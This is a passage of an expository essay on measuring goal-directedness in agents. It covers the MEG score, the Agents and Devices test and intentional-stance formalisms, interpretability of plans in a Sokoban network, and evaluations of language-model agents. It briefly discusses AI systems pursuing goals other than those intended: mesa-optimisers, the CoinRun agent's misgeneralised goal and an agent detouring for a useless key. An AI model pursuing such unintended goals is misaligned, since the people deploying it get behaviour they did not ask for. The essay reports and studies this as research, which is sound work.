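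One can read the score as the strength of the evidence from each choice. A score of 0.37 means that ten choices would typically multiply by about 40 the odds that the mouse is pursuing the cheese with this reliability rather than moving at random. Ten choices by a perfect mouse would multiply the odds by 1,024. Scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable, because a longer task offers more choices and so allows a higher total.

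A mouse that moves away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, with β at −ln 3. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such a mouse is also unlikely to be doing so by accident, and they mention that the score could be made negative when the mouse does worse than chance. Without the minus sign, the formula does not exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, because the perfect mouse scores 0.69 whether the observer assumes it likes or dislikes cheese.

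### A mouse that only turns left

If the cheese is instead always on the left, a mouse that turns left whatever it sees gets the cheese in every trial and scores 0.69, the highest possible. When the cheese was equally often on either side, the same mouse got it half the time and scored 0. If the cheese is on the left in 90 per cent of trials, the mouse scores 0.37, the same as the mouse that follows the cheese 90 per cent of the time. In this small world, the score depends only on how often the mouse gets the cheese.

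The CoinRun agent had the same advantage in training, where running right always led to the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under the conditions in which it was observed, and that the score can change when those conditions do. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the grid.

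An earlier paper, *Discovering Agents* (2022), includes a response to changed conditions in its definition of an agent. In its example, the mouse stands on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The experimenter lowers this probability to 0.1, lets the mouse know, and checks whether its rule for choosing a direction changes. The left-turning mouse would fail this test. But the method gives only a yes or a no, and MacDermott and colleagues object that the answer depends on which variables the observer labels as fixed features of the set-up, so two descriptions of the same mouse can give different results. They suggest computing their own score on data from such altered conditions, but leave this to later work.

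### Searching for a goal that fits

An observer who does not know what the mouse might want can try many utilities and keep the one with the highest score. This is easy if only the cheese matters, because the mouse can then prefer having it, prefer not having it, or be indifferent, and every other utility is a rescaled version of one of these three.

The observer still has to decide which outcomes the utilities may refer to. If they may refer to the mouse's own moves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can always say that the mouse wants to make the moves it makes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the mouse's position. They add that scoring a language model for its goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. But if the observer leaves out the variable that a system pursues, the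 score may be misleadingly low.

They tried both versions of the measure in a four-by-ten grid called CliffWorld, where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. When the goal was one square in size, an optimal agent's score for the true reward was 37.8 nats. The score fell to 16.8 when they enlarged the goal to three squares, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. With four squares, it rose slightly to 18.9.

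When they searched for the best-fitting utility instead, the average score over several runs stayed between 32 and 36. With the four-square goal, the utilities found by the search averaged 35.4, almost twice the score of the reward for which the agent's behaviour was optimal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so an observer who supposed that it wanted only those squares could predict its moves better. The search is also imperfect. With the one-square goal, it averaged only 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8.

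### Agent or device?

Random movement is a weak rival for any hypothesis about a goal. Nobody who watched the left-turning mouse would hesitate between "it wants the cheese" and "it moves at random". The obvious alternative is that it follows a simple rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with rules of this kind. They call a system a device if the observer predicts it by a rule that links its responses to its inputs, and an agent if the observer predicts it by a goal and the best way of reaching that goal. Giving the two descriptions equal odds at the start, they apply Bayes' rule:

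*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device).

*M*_agent is the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and *M*_device is their probability averaged over all the rules. Averaging matters because a rule that can respond differently to every situation can fit almost any moves, so it doesn't predict any specific ones.

They tried this on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device by more than 200 million to one. The test also favoured the device when the triangle followed the walls, although an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid them. A path straight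 to a balloon favoured the agent by about 940 to one, and a roundabout path of 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away favoured the agent by almost 100,000 to one. After 100 random steps, which neither description fits well, the probability that the triangle was a device was 92 per cent.

The experimenters could choose the triangle's path, as Heider and Simmel had done with theirs, so the result describes the path and not anything inside the triangle. The result also depends on what kinds of agent the observer considers possible. In one run the triangle headed for a balloon, then turned round and went to another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have called the triangle a device, but one who allowed for occasional changes would have called it an agent, by an enormous margin.

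To apply their formulas to the mouse, suppose the observer considers a single goal, the cheese, and devices with one response to cheese on the left and another to cheese on the right. If the observer starts with no idea how reliable a response is, a run of *k* identical responses has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1). If the mouse goes to the cheese in all of 20 trials, ten with the cheese on each side, *M*_agent is 1/21. A device needs two separate responses, each with a run of ten, so *M*_device is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121, and the probability of an agent is 85 per cent. If the cheese is on the left in all 20 trials, both averages are 1/21 and the probability stays at 50 per cent. This is correct, because those trials can't distinguish a mouse that follows cheese from one that turns left. MEG does not detect the tie, because it compares the goal only with chance.

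If a mouse instead turns left in all 20 trials, with the cheese on each side ten times, the probability that it is an agent is below 0.01 per cent. If the observer adds a second goal, reaching the left-hand square, and gives the two goals equal weight, the probability rises to 74 per cent, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. Orseau and colleagues allow for this, because they describe their probability as subjective and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

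### A goal for every behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let the observer attribute any beliefs to a system, as well as any goal. They start from a complete description of what the system would do after any series of inputs. They then look for an imagined environment, containing an event that counts as success, in which this behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, and the success event represents what it wants. The imagined environment need not resemble the system's real one.

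They prove that every behaviour that involves no chance is the single best behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. One such combination includes the belief that any departure from the behaviour makes success permanently impossible. The left-turning mouse acts optimally if it believes this about turning right, and the same reasoning applies to a clockwork toy. Behaviour that involves chance can tie for best, but it can be the single best behaviour only if the system's abilities are limited in some way.

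McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to tests like Orseau's, since being ideal for some goal does not distinguish agents from other systems. A Bayesian can answer by giving contrived goals very little weight, but has to choose how little. Orseau and colleagues noticed that everything might look like an agent in one version of their test, which penalises rules that take long to compute. They suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal's description twice. That may well produce sensible answers, but only because the observer already had an opinion about which answers are sensible.

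Beliefs inferred in this way can also be odd. McGregor and colleagues imagine a system that succeeds at once nine times out of ten and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. The system can't tell X from Y. Succeeding again in X would take action A, while succeeding for the first time in Y takes action B. Only one success counts, so what the system does in X makes no difference, and it should always choose B. An observer might conclude that the system is sure it is in Y, even though it is there only one time in ten.

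The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), discusses an old puzzle about an absent-minded driver, in which a system without memory does best by acting partly at random. In a simple version, the driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. The best he can do is toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home in a quarter of his attempts. MacDermott's formula gives 0 to any system that tosses a coin at every choice, so it would give this driver 0 however much he wanted to get home. Some later measures allow for such limits on ability.

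The three accounts give these results for a mouse watched for 20 trials, if the cheese is the only goal that the first two consider:

| Where the cheese is | What the mouse does | MEG score for the cheese | Probability that it is an agent | Is there a goal and belief for which only this behaviour is best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often on each side | Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 85% | Yes |
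| Equally often on each side | Always turns left | 0 | Below 0.01% | Yes |
| Always on the left | Always turns left | 0.69 | 50% | Yes |

McGregor and colleagues' framework determines which goals and beliefs an observer can attribute to a system without contradiction, but they concede that it does not determine which are worth attributing. The second question was important to Dennett, who thought the intentional stance was far more productive for some systems than for others.

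### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test MacDermott's measure on several awkward cases. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so all strategies are equally good for getting cheese, and wandering looks the same as pursuing it. They argue that any agent would therefore count as directed towards anything outside its influence.

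The measure already accounts for this, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, which makes all behaviours there equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem if we read the score as evidence, because behaviour in that grid provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

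The case does expose a different gap. A mouse that has always found cheese in one corner may go straight to that corner after someone has taken the cheese away. Its score for getting cheese is then 0, the same as if it were wandering. Taylor makes this objection with the example of a man who looks for matches in an empty drawer. An observer could instead measure goal-directedness towards the corner and would get a high score, but that score would leave out why the mouse goes there. McGregor's framework can include the reason, because the imagined environment may contain cheese that the real one lacks, but the drawback is that it may contain anything else as well.

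Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its random behaviour, too, is the same as its best behaviour. They grant that MacDermott's proof may cover this case, and it does. The stone can do only one thing, so *n* is 1, the logarithm of *n* is 0, and the score cannot exceed 0. A live mouse stuck in glue would also score 0, however hungry it was, so a low score may reflect a lack of opportunity.

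In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the answer here depends on how one draws up the model, because the mouse makes a choice and that choice leads to the result. But if both moves have the same utility, π_β gives each a probability of one half for every value of β, so the score is 0. They are right only in the sense that choosing a different variable, such as which side the mouse falls in from, would give a different score for a different goal.

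### Which cheese, and whose?

Their objection about detail is much harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may or may not accept cream cheese. It may want to eat now, or it may settle for cheese it can eat later, or even for legal ownership of the cheese. Any goal can be made more specific by adding another condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide whether the condition is part of the goal.

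The measure can settle such a question if the experimenter varies the condition. Suppose half the trials offer cheddar and half offer brie, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar but moves at random when there is brie. It reaches cheese 75 per cent of the time, so its score for "any cheese" is 0.13. Its score for "cheddar" is 0.69 in the cheddar trials and 0 in the brie trials, an average of 0.35, so the narrower goal scores higher. If every trial had offered cheddar, the two goals would have had the same score. No experimenter can vary everything, so some goals will always remain tied. A narrower goal may also score higher merely because the agent takes the shortest way to a broader one, as the CliffWorld agent does.

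Varying the conditions will not always distinguish a goal from one further along the same chain of events. If the mouse can affect its hunger only by getting the cheese, its score for relieving hunger can't be higher than its score for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove this in general and present it as an advantage, because an observer doesn't need to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. In the two-choice example, the scores are equal even if cheese relieves hunger only some of the time. Okasha's doubts about choosing between *g* and *c* when *b* leads to *g* and *g* leads to *c* therefore apply to the measure too. To separate the goals, an observer would have to break the link between cheese and hunger, for example by feeding the mouse beforehand, which is similar to the devaluation test.

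Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If mouse A moves away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may be making similar guesses about B. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MacDermott's method does not allow. Using game theory instead means assuming in advance whether the mice compete or cooperate, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

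Part of this difficulty comes from the way the example is set up. If each mouse sees only what the other did a moment earlier, the circularity becomes a sequence of steps. And if B always follows the same policy, the observer can treat it as part of A's surroundings, like the wind in CliffWorld, and score A as before. The measure doesn't readily apply to mice that keep adapting to each other, since A's score would hold only while B behaved the same way. But a quantity may be objective even if it is very hard to compute.

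### Is a relative measure good enough?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases, and from similar problems with looking for goals inside a system, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a system fits the model used to describe it. The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole do little to support this, since the formula handles all three. The objection about detail supports it well, and so does the mouse whose probability of being an agent rose from almost nothing to 74 per cent when the observer thought of another goal.

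Abel, Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta reached a similar conclusion without giving up on measurement. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that an observer must make four choices before asking whether a system is an agent: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could cause its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. Together, these choices are called a reference frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

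The term "reference frame" comes from physics, and the comparison helps to answer this objection. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both can be measured objectively. Similarly, two observers who agree on the grid, the trials and the utility must get 0.37 for the mouse that follows the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. Nobody can convert a score for cheese into a score for calories without examining the mouse's behaviour again.

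A relative score is still useful for comparisons within one frame. When MacDermott and colleagues made an agent in CliffWorld move at random more often, its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 nats when 10 per cent of its moves were random to 0.2 when half were. The score can also rank rival goals, as it did with cheddar and cheese. It can't establish that a system has no goals because, as MacDermott and colleagues warn, a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

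Rajcic and Søgaard accept such uses if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents want. But an observer who calls an agent persistent must have in mind some goal that it keeps pursuing, so observers would still have to choose a frame when using simulations.

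For a trained network, there may be a less arbitrary way to make that choice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might see which variables it pursues and better predict what it would do in new conditions. In 2024 they thought this kind of research was still at an early stage and measures based on behaviour were more practical.

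## The Sokoban network: finding a plan inside a learned agent

Researchers have since looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. Their version has an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

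Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They gave the network no rules of the game and no procedure for trying out moves in advance. It learned by reinforcement learning, gaining 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and losing 0.1 for every step. At each step, the network runs a picture of the board through three layers three times before choosing a move. Each pass is called a tick. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board, and these carry over from one step to the next.

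After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. Three rival networks, whose designs imitated planning procedures, solved between 56 and 84 per cent. The network also solved more levels if it had to stand still for a few steps at the start. Guez and colleagues expected a planner to benefit from extra time in this way. But they judged planning by behaviour alone, so they could not say whether the network worked out a route or relied on many rules of thumb.

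### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this design and examined it with probes, small models that learn to read a given piece of information from a network's activity. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto a given square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would later push a box off that square, and which way. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for the square and had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that received the picture of the board instead did far worse, so the network's activity must contain information about future moves that is hard to get directly from the picture.

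Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first showed an obvious but impassable route, then a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which allowed 15 extra ticks, the arrows more accurately predicted what it did later.

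Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own network of the same design. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The plans in its activity were worse than usual when it began to circle, and improved faster than usual while it did so. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The circling seems to give the plan time to form, though an onlooker might have called it aimless.

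### Altering the plan

A probe may be able to read a plan that the network doesn't use. A speedometer shows a car's speed, but pushing the needle down doesn't slow the car. To find out whether the plan affects the agent's moves, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the moves change too.

The probe gives each possible answer *k*, such as "a box will go left from here", the score *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* stands for the network's 32 numbers and *w*ₖ for the probe's weights for that answer. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activity, so that

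*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ and therefore *w*ₖ · *g*′ = *w*ₖ · *g* + |*w*ₖ|².

This always raises the score for answer *k*. If the network uses the same information as the probe, the agent should behave as if *k* were part of its plan.

They tried this on 400 levels designed so that the agent could solve them by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short one. The researchers altered the activity to indicate that the agent would never use the squares on the short route, and added an arrow at the start of the long one. When the choice was about the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size had the same result in 28 to 34 per cent. When the choice was about a box's path, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent for the deliberate changes and 4 to 32 per cent for the random ones.

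Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels that require long-term planning. They compared how accurately each probe predicted moves from the network's activity with how often altering that activity changed the agent's behaviour as intended. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a probe misses moves or predicts moves that never happen.

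| What the probe reads | Accuracy (F1) | Average effect of altering it | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent often did not follow a change that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so the best-case figure for box moves counts a success if the researchers could get the box to move in any of the other directions. The probes for the agent's moves and for the next box were fairly accurate, but altering the activity they read had little effect. Someone who had only read the activity would have thought that all this information guided the agent.

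### How a route forms

A year later, the same group found that they didn't need probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked at the network's channels one by one. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. In many channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction, such as right. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which together hold the routes of the boxes and the agent.

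The network builds a route in segments. The picture of the board first activates squares next to the boxes and targets, and connections between neighbouring squares then extend each segment one square at a time. Connections that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so a route generally turns only when something blocks it. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

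Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with individual steps. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall. On boards much larger than those used in training, long routes faded before they were complete. Strengthening the connections that extend routes let the network solve a 40-by-40 level it had previously failed.

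Altering the path channels for boxes changed the agent's next move as intended in 86 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the best probe had managed. The researchers think the probes had also drawn on channels that merely vary along with the plan. But a high success rate does not by itself show that a channel holds a plan, because the highest rate, 99.7 per cent, came from channels that hold only the next move. Altering those channels can change the next move without changing the plan. Bush's experiment is better evidence of a plan in this respect, because the researchers altered squares the agent had not yet reached and then watched how it solved the whole level.

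### Is it a standing plan?

A standing plan, such as the wasp *Ammophila* seems to have, is an ordering of acts that lasts, controls later acts, survives disturbance and can be revised only under certain conditions. The network's plan does last. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network solved 58 per cent fewer levels, compared with only about 10 per cent fewer when they did the same to the other 37 channels. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels hold the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. A follow-up study, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), compared networks with two and four layers. The four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, apparently by continuing the same plan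 from step to step.

It is less clear how far this is an *ordering* of acts. The arrows on the board mainly show which way a box will go from each square, and only roughly how soon. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues have not found what determines when it switches.

Bush and colleagues' experiments show that the agent's later acts depend on its plan. They are weaker evidence on whether the plan survives disturbance, because the researchers held the altered plan in place by repeating their changes to the short route at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the agent towards a worse plan, the network usually formed a better one. This might be because the network readily drops bad plans, or because the researchers had changed only one square and left the rest of the old plan intact.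 The agent's own plans are fairly stable. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait instead of walking in a circle, it then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent of levels or more. But moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes led it to choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

The wasp revises her plan only after certain visits to the nest, whereas the network receives a new picture at every step and can change its plan at any tick. Researchers can partly identify what causes these changes, such as a wall across the route or a stronger alternative. The network therefore has a lasting plan that controls what it does, though this plan seems less firmly fixed than the wasp's.

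A network can also have a plan without keeping it between moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that affected behaviour in a ResNet, a type of network that keeps no activity from one step to the next and so has to work out its route afresh before every move, as the minimax program does for noughts and crosses.

### Does the network represent its goal?

A network could represent a series of moves without representing what they are meant to achieve, just as directions to a railway station may list every turn without mentioning the station.

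The Sokoban network represents where the boxes have to go. Eight channels mainly mark the target squares, and the network builds routes backwards from those squares, so the position of a target helps to determine the agent's moves long before a box arrives there. This is close to Okasha's suggestion that a goal-directed system has an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. As far as anyone knows, the tick has no comparable state.

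But the network could mark a target square without representing a box on it as something to be achieved. The targets are visible in every picture, so the network can find them again at each step. Bush and colleagues also found that it formed plans on boards from which they had removed the agent, leaving nothing to push the boxes. A planner that represented the outcome and what it takes to achieve it should have no reason to form such a plan. The network had never encountered a board without an agent, so this may just be an error caused by unfamiliar input, but it suggests that the network links boxes to targets whether or not the boxes can be moved there.

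Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. They argue that the values in the path channels work rather like estimates of how good each route is. They also found that these values differ from what training rewarded. In one level, a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. The researchers inserted both routes into the network's activity, each two squares short of completion, and the network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

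Training favoured short routes because each step reduced the reward. The network itself tends to pick routes that connect quickly, which on an ordinary board are usually the short ones. If it picks whichever route connects first, the process is more like a race than a comparison of outcomes. In 2024 the group looked for signs that the network rated complete plans and chose the best, and found none. The later work shows that routes compete, but it does not clearly show that the network compares their outcomes.

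Researchers can't devalue a target for a network with frozen weights, but they could erase the signal for one target from its activity, or add one for an empty floor square, and see whether its routes change. In the closest test so far, altering the information about the next target had an effect in only 5 per cent of cases. The probe read that information poorly even before the change, so this is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the next target.

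### Two animats with the same score

Some researchers would look inside an agent for a different reason, to find out whether it contains a distinct individual that a goal could belong to. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares simulated creatures, called animats, that evolved in a very simple world. Blocks fall from above, and an animat scores by moving sideways to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Its brain has at most eight elements, each either on or off. In 13 of 50 runs, each lasting 60,000 generations, the animats evolved to make no mistakes.

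Albantakis discusses two animats. In one, signals pass only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, two elements in the middle also affect each other. She applies integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness whose measure, Φ, reflects how far the parts of a system constrain one another. Φ is zero for the one-way brain, which she regards as a cascade of switches that only an observer would treat as a unit. The two connected elements have a Φ above zero, so she counts them as an entity in their own right. On her view, only such an entity could have goals that mean something to the system itself, and even this animat is far from having them.

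She also warns that a brain may not use the information an observer can decode from it, and Taufeeque's table illustrates this problem. However, her own criterion, Φ, measures something different from theirs. The ResNet would score zero on Φ because its signals run one way, but altering its plan still changes its moves. Predicting or redirecting an agent requires knowing about its plan. Φ does not help with that, since both animats catch and avoid exactly the same blocks.

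### Can researchers find goals inside a network?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that behaviour provides an objective measure of goal-directedness, and they are no more confident that a system's internals do. They argue that different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways, so there may be no common internal sign of it. They also argue that a goal depends partly on the world outside. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow, and nothing in its head would then identify the goal as cheese.

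To support the first argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points into two groups, but the points came from different places. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They acknowledge that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded, but think these failed because networks do not encode goals directly.

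This result has little bearing on the Sokoban probes. Two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order, and ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A classifier that compares raw weights has to handle this variation, whereas a probe is trained on the activity of a single network and can be checked against what that network later does. The small networks are also poor examples of systems with goals, because on Butlin's account they, like image classifiers, have functions but no goals.

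The general limits on what a probe can show still apply. A probe trained on one network will not usually work on another, and researchers who find no plan may have looked for the wrong kind of encoding. In this case the encoding was fairly consistent. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four more networks of the same design that they had trained separately, but they warn that other designs may solve the puzzle differently.

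Taufeeque's Sokoban network receives pictures in which each target is a red square. Its activity may show a plan to move boxes to those squares, but it can't show whether the goal is to put boxes on targets or on anything red. Targets and red squares coincided throughout training, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. To separate them, researchers would have to change the colours and watch what the agent does.

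*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. In the Sokoban network, such a test could make a single change to where the network's activity marks a target, then follow that activity over the next few steps. If the network kept building routes to the false target, it would be storing the target's position. If the mark soon returned to the right place, the network would be reading the position from the picture at each step.

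A goal can guide a system over a long period even if the system keeps recomputing it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models keep to a goal by repeatedly computing it from the text in their context instead of carrying the same internal state forward. If so, changing the internal state once might have little lasting effect, while changing the text could redirect everything the model does next.

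## Language-model agents: a navigation test and an incident investigation

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in words, as a task that someone writes into the prompt. The model replies with text that includes an action. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The prompt shows what somebody asked for, which does not settle what the agent's goal is. The model was first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and further training rewarded some ways of responding over others. It may bring tendencies from either stage to the task.

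### Walking to a goal square

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such tendencies in a setting where they knew the best move at every step. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text, one symbol per square, and moved one square at a time. If it had seen only part of the grid, a failure might have come from poor memory or exploration. Even the strongest language models did badly in partly visible grids and often retraced their steps.

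The grids had 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floor to mazes. In the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the agent's moves lay on a shortest route, and in the largest, 79 per cent did. Every move on open floor lay on a shortest route, but only 67 per cent of moves in the mazes did.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal, all of which left the task equally hard. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. This is evidence against explaining its behaviour by a simple habit such as always moving right, which fitted the CoinRun agent well.

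A key the agent didn't need still affected its behaviour. In one set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. The 75 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because over 97 per cent of the moves were optimal, which left few others to count, and some wrong moves would lead towards the key by chance.

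A third kind of grid offers a cleaner comparison. It had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. We would expect about half if the key had not mattered and the agent had no other preference between the routes. The agent reached the goal in 71 per cent of these runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grids without a key. This difference could easily be due to chance.

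Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from text about games that keys bring progress, and that the instruction to reach the goal does not always override this association. The agent that collected surplus keys in the game with chests behaved similarly, but its own training had rewarded it for using keys. The language model might instead have made its detours as a precaution, because the prompt explained what keys and doors were, although the agent could see that there was no door. Calling the same object a leaf would help to decide between these explanations. If the agent then ignored it, the meaning of the word "key" must have caused the detours, and the researchers could then vary what the prompt said about doors.

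### What the model's activity contains

The model writes out some reasoning before it moves. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity just before and just after this reasoning. Using the activity from before the reasoning, the best probe identified roughly 70 to 76 per cent of squares correctly. It labelled the goal's true position as the goal in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its single best guess of the goal's position was on average less than two squares away, even in the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls.

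This probe had a hidden layer of 1,024 units and was more powerful than the ones researchers used on the Sokoban network. A probe without that layer scored only 39 per cent on grids where the larger one scored 76. The model's activity evidently contains the information, but not in a form that a very simple probe can extract.

After the reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, but a probe for the agent's plan predicted the next move correctly in 66 per cent of cases, up from 42 per cent. For longer sequences, the probe did better using activity from before the reasoning, predicting the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but guessing five identical moves would also beat that rate, because a walker often keeps going in the same direction.

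The blurred map might explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate information rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The inference is reasonable but not secure. The agent has only four directions to choose from, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the agent's choices fitted the real grid better than the recovered map. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as sensible.

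The researchers also replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the symbols for the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid's symbols is close to showing the model a different grid. Replacing a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. We therefore know that the model's activity contains information about the goal square, but not that the model steers by the particular activity that the probes read. The evidence that the Sokoban network steers by its plan is stronger, because researchers redirected that network by altering the plan itself.

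### Unable, or not trying?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate inability from lack of effort without looking inside the model. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the abilities it has to achieve the goal it has been given. Their measure compares three average results on a task:

goal-directedness = (*R*_actual − *R*_random) / (*R*_able − *R*_random).

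*R*_actual is how well the model does, *R*_random is how well random choices would do, and *R*_able is how well the model could do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The hard part is finding *R*_able, which the researchers estimated from simpler tasks. In one experiment, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks it was given. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but a typical measurement was off by 10 per cent. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of a single block, as a separate task, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size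 about every block and always used the two that seemed tallest.

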